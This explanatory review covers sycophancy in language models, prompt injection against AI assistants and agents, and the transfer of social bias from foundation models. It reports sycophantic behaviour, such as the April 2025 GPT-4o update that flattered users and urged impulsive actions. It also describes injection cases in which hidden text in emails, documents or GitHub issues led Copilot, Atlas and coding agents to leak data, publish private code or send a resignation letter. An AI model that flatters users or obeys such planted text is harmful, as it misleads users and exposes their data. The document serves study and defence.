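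Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 times out of 100. The gap between the two answers' scores is then the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. Training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by (55/45)^β.

| Training pressure, β | Model that first agreed 50% of the time | Model that first agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 2.7% |
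| 10 | 88% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 36% |

Strong training favours the higher-scoring answer even when its lead is small, so the trained model does not copy the raters' 55–45 split. The second column shows that a model that begins by nearly always correcting the user is harder to move towards agreement. If raters instead preferred the correcting answer 55 times out of 100, a model that began by agreeing half the time would agree only 12% of the time at β = 10.

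Training can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on whether the reward model scores agreement or correction higher. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When they repeatedly sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

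### Doubts about blaming the raters

Real training data shows only a weak preference for agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between pairs of answers. The share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right.

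Some effects were larger than the averages suggest. When users made unsound moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study diverse values. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a test of social sycophancy, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from other datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's account of the situation. These differences are modest, but the worked example shows that a modest preference can be enough.

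Replacing human raters with AI does not necessarily remove sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking schemes for 20 admirable qualities, chosen as likely to favour sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model with each scheme and with an opposite version. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the schemes promoted the qualities and in 36.9% when the schemes discouraged them.

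Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) present a more serious challenge in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three open models after each stage of training. Developers usually fine-tune a model on example conversations between pretraining and preference training, so that it learns to respond as an assistant. On the ELEPHANT test, nearly all the increase in sycophancy came before preference training.

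| Model | After pretraining | After example conversations | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 74% |
| OLMo 3 | 53% | 84% | 88% |
| Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% |

Across three tests and three models, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One test measured whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects, and the models did worst on it right after pretraining. Some of the weakness therefore exists before models are trained to be assistants.

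These results are evidence against preference training as the main direct cause in those three models, but raters' preferences may still have had an indirect effect. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations, and the small models could have picked up the raters' preferences by imitating that text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence, and their models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. If developers train on one another's output, sycophancy could spread between companies even where nobody collects new preferences.

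### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more sycophantic, apparently because of a change in rewards. The company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

In the update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

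The update did well in OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release.

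OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Because OpenAI controls the model centrally, it spread the fault in two days and withdrew it almost as fast, without users having to do anything. This illustrates the appeal of correcting a model upstream. But the correction did nothing for users of rival chatbots, and it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o that was not free of sycophancy either. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time.

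OpenAI's account is useful because outsiders rarely learn how a company set its rewards. But it is weaker as evidence of cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes.

### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from American states and territories wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Inside Investigator, which quotes the letter. The recipients included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and also Character Technologies and other makers of companion chatbots, some of whose users are minors. The officials plainly regarded sycophancy as a problem across competing products.

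The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists tragedies cited in the coalition's letter, including the suicides of two teenagers and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The attorneys general asked the companies for safety tests, recall procedures and clear warnings, and wanted them to commit to changes by 16 January 2026. The law firm Fox Rothschild reports that they also sought independent audits and warned that such outputs could be "dark patterns", or manipulative designs, that break existing state laws.

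The letter contains allegations that no court had tested. To show that sycophancy caused a death, an investigator would have to establish what the chatbot wrote, how it affected the person, and whether a less agreeable reply would probably have changed the outcome. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make it plausible that sycophancy has some influence on judgment, but they involved adults in ordinary quarrels and did not measure delusion or self-harm. Addressing the letter to 13 companies also does not show that all 13 had caused similar harm.

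### Whether competition rewards flattery

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because people prefer chatbots that approve of them. If so, competition could explain why sycophancy recurs even among companies that share no technology. It might also push companies to make their chatbots increasingly sycophantic.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested the second possibility. About 1,500 Americans made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They first stated which way they were leaning, and then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. About 62% of the points the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. The share rose to 77% for a version told to be more supportive, but participants found that version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely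 to want to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance showed no significant upward or downward trend after 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies are competing to make their models more flattering.

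The two studies are compatible because they asked users to compare different things. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred approval to criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that users did not want more support than chatbots usually give. A company might therefore lose users by making its chatbot blunter and gain none by making it more fawning, which would keep competitors at a similar level of flattery. However, similar training could produce the same pattern, and neither study observed companies' decisions or customers switching products. Commercial signals can also mislead a company, as with the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days even though the users who tried it seemed to like it.

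Agreeable advice was sometimes beneficial. Conversations with the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of surveyed experts had expected them to move apart. The chatbot still supplied facts and some opposing arguments. This benefit largely disappeared with the more supportive version. Decisions about money may differ from personal quarrels, in which the chatbot receives only one side's account.

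### The same model in different products

Companies also shape a chatbot's manner after training. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models the same prompts through the consumer website and through the developer programming interface. They measured whether the models validated users, softened criticism, accepted the user's account, or told both parties to a conflict that they were not at fault.

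| Model | Sycophantic answers, consumer website | Sycophantic answers, programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82% | 64% |
| Claude | 64% | 45% |
| Gemini | 57% | 47% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 68% |

DeepSeek's result came mainly from the last measure, on which it cleared both parties in 43% of conflicts on the website and 82% through the programming interface. Consumer products may have extra instructions, filters or memory, but the study could not show which of these mattered. Most research on sycophancy uses the programming interface, so it may understate how much sycophancy ordinary users of three of these products experience.

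Personal information can have a similar effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This suggests that a memory feature can make a product more sycophantic without any change to its model. The profiles and questions were artificial, so these figures do not measure how often real users get bad advice.

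### Whether newer models flatter less

Newer models give in to direct pressure less often. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested 38 models in short scenes in which, for example, a user insisted that 5 × 9 = 54 or begged for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for those released since mid-2025.

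Parikh also asked 45 models to choose between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Adding "right?" to a suggestion made early GPT models 4 percentage points more likely to endorse it, but later ones 28 points less likely. Claude and Qwen models changed in the same direction. The options were equally defensible and the newer models were still reacting to the user's wording, so this change is not the same as better judgment.

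Other measurements show less progress. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's Gemini models became more sycophantic between generations 2.0 and 2.5, with the average score rising from 1.43 to 1.83. The score then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann found that recent models gave no more balanced advice than those of 2024. Developers may have trained models to withstand an insistent user without making their ordinary advice less one-sided. When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models were more likely to agree than when he asked a neutral question, by an average of 19.6 percentage points.

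## Hidden instructions that hijack assistants reading email, web pages and documents

Chatbots can also follow instructions that come from neither the user nor the company that made the product. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a neighbour's email about a street party, and one sentence in the email asks for any summary to be in rhyme. The user wanted a plain summary, but the assistant writes one in rhyme because it has treated text it was meant to summarise as an instruction.

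Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. An injected instruction to write a rhyme does no harm. But if the assistant can also search the user's files and send messages, a sentence in a stranger's email might get it to send someone a confidential contract. The user may never see the sentence, because a sender can make text invisible to people but readable by software.

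### One stream of text

Before the model starts on the summary, the software around it joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email into a single sequence. The model then does what it does with any text, which is to estimate

P(next word | developer's instructions, user's request, email)

Every word in a language model's input can affect its answer, and the input has no separate place for instructions. A developer can put markers around an email and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the markers are more text in the same input, and the model has learned to respect them only from examples, so it may still follow the email's instructions when they are unlike those it was trained on.

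Databases once had a problem that looks much the same. They take commands in a language called SQL, and a careless programmer may build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a web form. A malicious visitor can then enter a command where the form asks for a name. Programmers fixed this with the parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's entry separately to fill the blank. The database never runs the entry as a command, whatever it contains.

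In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that security staff who know SQL injection may expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token, and there may never be an equivalent fix. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less access tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

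Filters, markers and training make injection less likely to succeed, but they don't rule it out. If each hostile message has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 different messages has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one works. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that keeps good logs may notice the failures before a message succeeds, which is why David C recommends watching for failed attempts.

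### From a research warning to Microsoft 365 Copilot

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when most of the concern was about users who tried to subvert the chatbot they were talking to. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first academic account of attacks by people who never interact with the chatbot directly, but put instructions on a web page or in an email for someone else's assistant to read. The researchers demonstrated these attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on tools that complete programmers' code, and on applications they had built with GPT-4. When Bing Chat read the page open in a user's browser, text on the page that the user could not see affected its answers.

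Greshake and colleagues gave examples of attacks but did not measure how often they worked. They also considered future personal assistants that could read email, see personal data and send messages. Such an assistant might leak its user's data without anyone noticing, or forward the hostile message to other people's assistants, spreading it like a computer worm.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider extract private information by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft's official description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), was "Ai command injection", which suggests the comparison David C later criticised. Microsoft repaired the flaw, but *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill,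 2026) reported another in June 2026 that needed a single click.

In December 2026, the EchoLeak team, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more flaws that again required no click from the victim (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that the hostile email could sit unopened until the user asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot would then retrieve the email along with other material and follow the instructions in it. Copilot could now display images, create files and run code, and each ability created a new way for data to leak. Microsoft's protections against injection stopped none of the three attacks.

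Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed the last of them on 15 November. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. OpenAI had the same advantage when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. But Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak did not protect Copilot from three similar attacks the following year.

### Browsers and coding agents

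Some browsers now include an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks for the user by opening pages, clicking and typing. OpenAI launched one such browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change what its agent did. Brave, a browser company, had earlier disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser, and it warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to such attacks.

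Brave competes with these products, but OpenAI's own testing supports the warning. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across a hostile email in the inbox and follows its instructions, sending the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

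Coding agents read and change software, which programmers often keep in online folders called repositories. On the website GitHub, anyone can report a problem with a public repository by posting an "issue". In *GitLost*, Levi describes how researchers at the security company Noma used an issue to make GitHub's agent fetch data from the same organisation's private repositories and publish it in a public comment. In *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, Cross (2026) reports that the attack worked on agents running on Claude or Copilot that had permission to read repositories across the organisation.

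Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a related weakness. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, a security group at Mozilla, in which a clean-looking repository could expose a programmer's computer to remote control and put passwords at risk.

These products share a design that feeds outside text and instructions to a model together. They come from several companies and do not all use the same model, so, as with sycophancy, inheritance from a single model cannot explain the pattern.

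There is much less evidence of harm than of the flaw itself. Cato knows of no customers affected by its three findings, and Cross reports no confirmed use of GitLost by criminals. Cato and Noma sell security products and gain from publicity, but Microsoft's fixes confirm that the Copilot flaws were real.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described fraudulent emails, found by the security company Barracuda, that were designed to manipulate both the human reader and any AI assistant. Such attempts do not prove that any theft has succeeded, but a successful theft could easily go unnoticed because the victim would see only an ordinary answer to an ordinary question.

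### How permissions determine the damage

How much a hidden instruction can do depends on what private data the product can access, whose text it reads, and what it can do without a user's approval. David C gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV to get a better score, but the tool can't do anything except score CVs.

| Product | Outside text it reads | Private data it can reach | What it can do | What a hidden instruction could cause |
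|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email summariser with no other tools | The email | None beyond the email | Show the user a summary | A misleading summary |
| CV-scoring tool | Applicants' CVs | Only the application it is scoring | Give a score | An interview for an unsuitable applicant |
| GitHub agent in the GitLost test | Issues that anyone can post | The organisation's private repositories | Post public comments | Publication of private code |
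| Atlas agent logged in to the user's email | Emails and web pages | The user's messages and accounts | Send, click and type | An unwanted resignation |

All four products could follow the same kind of hidden instruction, but the summariser can at worst mislead its user, while the GitHub agent can publish a company's secrets. Removing one of the agent's permissions would reduce that risk. If it could read only the public repository, a hostile issue could not expose private code. If it could read everything but publish nothing, the code might end up in a draft that only employees saw. If it could read only text written by employees, a stranger could not manipulate it, though a dishonest employee still could.

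An agent that can act can do harm without exposing private data, as the resignation letter shows. OpenAI advises people to give Atlas narrow instructions and to use it without logging in to their accounts when the task allows. It also designs its agents to ask for confirmation before steps such as sending an email or completing a purchase. These requests protect users only if they read them carefully, which they may stop doing after approving many harmless ones.

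David C recommends the stricter rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger who sends an email has no right to search the recipient's files, so an assistant reading that email should not be able to either. Ordinary program code can enforce this limit even when the model has been fooled. However, the limit makes the assistant less useful. A company may want it to answer a customer's question from internal files, which requires reading an outsider's text, consulting private data and sending a reply.

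Permissions can also become riskier after launch. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, on the website of Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), describes a hypothetical purchasing agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to payments, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the purchasing agent can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.

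### Whether anyone can remove the flaw

OpenAI puts much of its effort into training the model. It built an automated attacker, a language model that writes hidden instructions. The attacker tests each one in a simulation of how the Atlas agent would respond, then revises it and tries again. It learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. OpenAI trains the agent to resist the attacks that succeed, and by 22 December 2025 it had given all Atlas users a version trained this way.

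OpenAI expects such work to reduce the risk substantially, but wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It did not publish failure rates from before and after the training, so outsiders cannot judge how much the new version improved.

Security agencies put more weight on limiting what a fooled model can do. David C argues that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. In joint guidance, the six agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. TinyFish, a technology company, quotes a passage that puts containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. Giving an assistant access to all of a company's email would be hard to reconcile with this advice.

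*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC's further interim guidance, issued in August 2026, recommended human oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment). According to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), the NCSC wants organisations to decide how much freedom an agent needs before choosing technical controls, and not to rely on the model's own safety features.

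In October 2026, Boero drew on interviews with five security experts to report, in *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, that even the best models could not yet fend off prompt injection. Faisal reports that Cato's researchers judged in December that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams. Companies give employees email accounts even though some fall for scams, so an assistant that was rarely fooled might be safe enough for many jobs. But a message that fools one copy of an assistant will probably fool many others with the same permissions, whereas a scam that deceives one employee may not deceive the next. The developer can correct all those copies at once, but only after discovering the attack.

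## Social bias carried from a foundation model into applications

Inheritance from a single model may matter more for social bias than for invented sources, flattery or prompt injection, which it cannot fully explain. Researchers have tested the inheritance of social bias directly by altering or measuring a model's stereotypes, adapting the model to a task, and checking whether its bias in that task followed those stereotypes.

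Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named the idea behind these tests the bias transfer hypothesis. It holds that stereotypes and other biased associations in a pretrained model carry over to the tasks developers fine-tune it for, where they can cause further harm. A weaker version, which they trace to the Stanford report by Bommasani and colleagues, holds that the pretrained model determines most of the downstream harm. Later researchers also applied the hypothesis to prompting.

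Both versions are causal claims. If they are true, reducing bias in a foundation model should reduce bias in the applications built on it.

### Two measures of bias

Intrinsic bias is social bias measured in a foundation model before anyone adapts it to a task. Steed and colleagues measured it with pairs of sentences such as "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse". They compared the model's probability for each sentence with a baseline in which they hid the job, to correct for any general preference for one pronoun:

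intrinsic bias = log(p_she ÷ b_she) − log(p_he ÷ b_he)

Here p is the probability of the sentence when it names the job, and b is the baseline probability. If naming the job triples the probability of the sentence with "she" and halves that of the sentence with "he", the bias is log 3 − log 0.5, or about 1.8. A bias of zero would mean that naming the job favoured neither pronoun.

Unequal treatment in a task, often called extrinsic bias, needs a different measure. Steed and colleagues trained a program to recognise people's jobs from online biographies after removing the pronouns. For each job, they calculated

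task bias = share of "she" biographies recognised ÷ share of "he" biographies recognised

The program was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". At that rate, if it recognised 60 of 100 surgeons described as "she", it would recognise 78 of 100 described as "he". A recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would overlook more of the women.

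A model can score high on one measure and low on the other. For example, it may strongly associate nurses with women and still recognise male nurses, because their biographies mention wards and patients.

### Reducing bias before fine-tuning

An early experiment supported the idea that reducing bias in a foundation model can also reduce it in models fine-tuned from it. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that predicts missing words, on one dataset while reducing its bias. They then fine-tuned it again on another dataset without trying to reduce bias further.

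One bias the researchers studied occurs in programs that detect hate speech, which often flag harmless sentences because they mention a group such as Muslims. To reduce this bias, they first trained a model on posts from the social network Gab, penalising it whenever removing a group's name would have greatly changed its classification. They then trained it on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and tested it on harmless sentences from the New York Times that mentioned various groups.

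| Training | Harmless sentences correctly passed |
|---|---|
| Stormfront only | 73% |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 77% |
| Gab with bias reduction, then Stormfront | 81% |
| Stormfront with bias reduction | 84% |

Reducing a model's bias on Gab still helped after the model had trained on Stormfront. But training on Gab without bias reduction produced about half of the same improvement over training on Stormfront alone, and reducing bias directly in the final task worked better.

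The method was less successful in other tests. When the researchers moved from recognising jobs to working out whom a pronoun refers to, the bias-reduced model scored 9.3 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on others. The gap was 10.5 points without bias reduction, but 8.0 points for a model that had skipped the job-recognition task. Attempts to reduce several biases at once also gave mixed results.

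Jin and colleagues reduced bias through fine-tuning, without changing pretraining. Their experiment therefore shows that a reduction made this way can last through a second round of fine-tuning, but not how much bias from pretraining remains after the first.

Steed and colleagues tested whether social bias carries over from a foundation model into applications by altering RoBERTa before fine-tuning. In some versions they used a method that removes stereotyped associations from the model's internal representation of words. In others they added random noise or skipped pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on one of two tasks, either classifying over 400,000 biographies by job, with 28 jobs to choose from, or detecting toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia.

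Removing stereotyped associations lowered the intrinsic bias, but the program was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Even a model with no pretraining had nearly the same biases across jobs as the ordinary one. The correlation between the two was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. In the toxicity task, skipping pretraining or adding noise modestly reduced the typical bias, but not the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay".

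Intrinsic bias and task bias correlated in the ordinary model, at 0.43 for jobs and 0.59 for words that identify groups, but the fine-tuning data explained most of this correlation. When the share of a job's biographies that used "she" was 10% higher, the task ratio was 6.5% higher. A 0.3 drop in intrinsic bias, as the repair achieved for nurses, was associated with only a 0.5% change in the task ratio. Web pages and online biographies come from the same society, so a bias may look inherited when the model has learned it afresh from the fine-tuning data.

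Pretraining still affected how well correcting the data reduced bias. When the researchers removed every mention of the identity words from the toxicity data, a model without pretraining lost its old pattern of bias, but the pretrained model kept its own, with a correlation of 0.93 between its biases before and after the removal. It classed the word "gay" on its own as toxic, probably because the word appeared as an insult in the web text used for pretraining. Balancing the number of "she" and "he" biographies for each job also made little difference to the pretrained model's bias.

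### What prompting leaves in place

Many companies now adapt models by prompting, a method that earlier tests of the hypothesis mostly left out. In the Apple study *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four models already fine-tuned to follow instructions: Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon and Mistral.

Their main test used 3,160 sentences that each contain two jobs and a pronoun, similar to "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was". In half of them, the pronoun could refer to either job. To measure bias before prompting, the researchers checked which job the model gave a higher probability as the next words. They then posed the same problem as a multiple-choice question, alone or after three worked examples.

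The bias for each of 40 jobs was the percentage of sentences with a male pronoun in which the model chose that job, minus the percentage with a female pronoun. For example, if a model chose "mechanic" in 70% of sentences with "he" and 40% of those with "she", the bias was 30 points. Each model's overall bias was the average size of these gaps, ignoring their direction.

| Model | Average bias before prompting | Average bias with three examples | Correlation across jobs |
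|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 points | 25.7 points | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 points | 11.2 points | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 points | 27.1 points | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 points | 29.2 points | 0.98 |

The correlation was at least 0.94 for every model, with or without examples. A model nearly always linked the same jobs to men before and after prompting.

The researchers also tested other social groups by asking one model questions about short stories. The correlation was at least 0.98 for age, 0.79 for physical appearance and 0.69 for religion, but as low as 0.42 for nationality. The age figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on two categories, old and not old, each measured in five runs. If the runs agree closely, the data form two clusters, and the correlation will be near 1 as long as the clusters keep their order.

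Prompts intended to remove gender bias worked on some models and not others.

| Remedy | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 points | 9.9 points | 28.2 points |
| Instruct the model to be fair | 25.8 points | 11.8 points | 29.7 points |
| Ask it to reconsider its answer | 29.6 points | 10.6 points | 29.6 points |
| Replace loaded terms with neutral ones, then ask again | 5.7 points | 6.0 points | 18.0 points |
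| State a reversed stereotype first | 9.3 points | 18.1 points | 12.3 points |

Using neutral terms reduced bias in all three models, most of all in the smaller Llama, but lowered the accuracy of some. A sentence reversing a stereotype, such as a claim that most members of a typically female occupation are men, reduced bias in two models but nearly doubled it in Llama 3 70B, which overcorrected and began to favour the opposite stereotypes.

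In an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) also instructed models to be sexist. This raised the smaller Llama's average bias from 27.8 to 32.8 points. The correlation between bias before and after prompting stayed at 0.92 or more in all four models, whether the instructions called for fairness or sexism.

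### Why fine-tuning and prompting may differ

The results from RoBERTa and Llama can both be right, because fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, while prompting changes only the text it reads. Training on hundreds of thousands of biographies can overwrite what a model learned about surgeons with whatever biases the biographies contain, but a prompt leaves the model's old associations in place.

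But the studies also used different models, tasks and measures. RoBERTa fills in gaps using the words on both sides, whereas Llama is far larger and predicts the next word. Steed and colleagues compared a model's choice of pronouns with its errors in a separate task. The Apple researchers used one measure and nearly the same sentences throughout, which makes a high correlation more likely.

In *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024) removed several of these differences by fine-tuning and prompting the same eight small models. They measured intrinsic gender bias with three tests and task bias with three others, which gave nine correlations between the two for each method of adaptation. All nine were higher with prompting (0.29 to 0.44) than after fine-tuning (−0.02 to 0.25), as the explanation predicts.

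The support is modest. With only eight models, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be due to chance. The correlations with prompting were also far below Apple's, partly because the two studies measured different things. Kaneko and colleagues tested whether more biased models produce more biased applications, while Apple's study, by Sivakumar and colleagues, tested whether a model stereotypes the same jobs most before and after prompting. A company choosing between two foundation models needs the first kind of result, which Apple's correlations do not provide.

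Some results suggest that whether bias carries over doesn't depend only on whether the parameters change. The Apple researchers compared Mistral and Falcon before and after the fine-tuning that taught them to follow instructions. This training changed the parameters, but the correlation between the biases before and after was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. Jin and colleagues froze most of the parameters in the second round of training to preserve their repair. Bias fell in one of three cases and rose in the other two, perhaps because a frozen model has to rely on cruder clues.

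More recent work shows that reductions in intrinsic bias can persist after fine-tuning. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) prompted versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi with questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" If a model assigned a probability of 70% to "women" and 30% to "men", the gap was 40 points. The researchers trained the models to narrow such gaps while largely preserving their other language abilities.

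They then used the models to predict people's credit risk, income and employment. Predictions became fairer between men and women in most combinations of model, dataset and measure, including after fine-tuning, with no significant loss of accuracy. This result is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the researchers changed the intrinsic bias and then observed the effect. The result also limits how far the findings on RoBERTa apply to newer models.

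Adapting a model probably removes an inherited bias only to the extent that it changes the associations the task depends on. Fine-tuning on a large set of biographies directly teaches a model about jobs and the people who hold them. Training a model to follow instructions may barely change its associations between jobs and people, even though it alters many parameters. None of these studies compared models, tasks and amounts of fine-tuning together, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess.

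### Why a high correlation can mislead

Correlation measures whether biases follow the same pattern, so it stays the same if they all shrink by the same proportion. Suppose a model's bias is 40 points for mechanics, 20 for drivers and −20 for nurses, where a minus sign means a link to women. If prompting halves all three, the correlation between the old and new figures is exactly 1. Llama 3 70B showed a similar result, as its average bias roughly halved while the correlation was 0.94. An applicant would benefit from the smaller bias even though "transfer" was nearly perfect by this measure.

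A high correlation also doesn't show that one bias caused the other, as Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge. Their "before" and "after" figures come from questioning each model in two ways without changing its parameters. The biases of all four models also largely matched the actual shares of men and women in American jobs. Llama's bias before prompting would therefore probably correlate with Mistral's bias after it, though neither model inherited its bias from the other. To isolate inheritance, researchers would need to show that a model's bias predicts bias in its own applications better than in those of other models.

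### Fairness choices that limit later developers

An upstream choice can affect an application even when the application does not inherit the property the developer wanted. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *AI Supply Chains* with over 10,000 image classifiers that distinguished water birds from land birds in photographs. Water birds usually appeared against water, so a classifier could do well by using the background. The researchers treated the background like a person's sex or race and measured whether it affected the results.

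They trained each base model to minimise

prediction error + α × unfairness

where a higher α puts more weight on fairness. They used three definitions of unfairness, including a difference in how often the two backgrounds led to a positive result and a difference in false positives. They then fine-tuned the last layer of each model, again with various definitions and weights.

The later developer could undo the fairness built into the base model. But the more strongly the researchers had enforced fairness upstream, the more accuracy the later developer had to give up for a given level of fairness. The upstream definition of fairness affected this trade-off more than the downstream one did, and matching the two definitions brought no consistent benefit.

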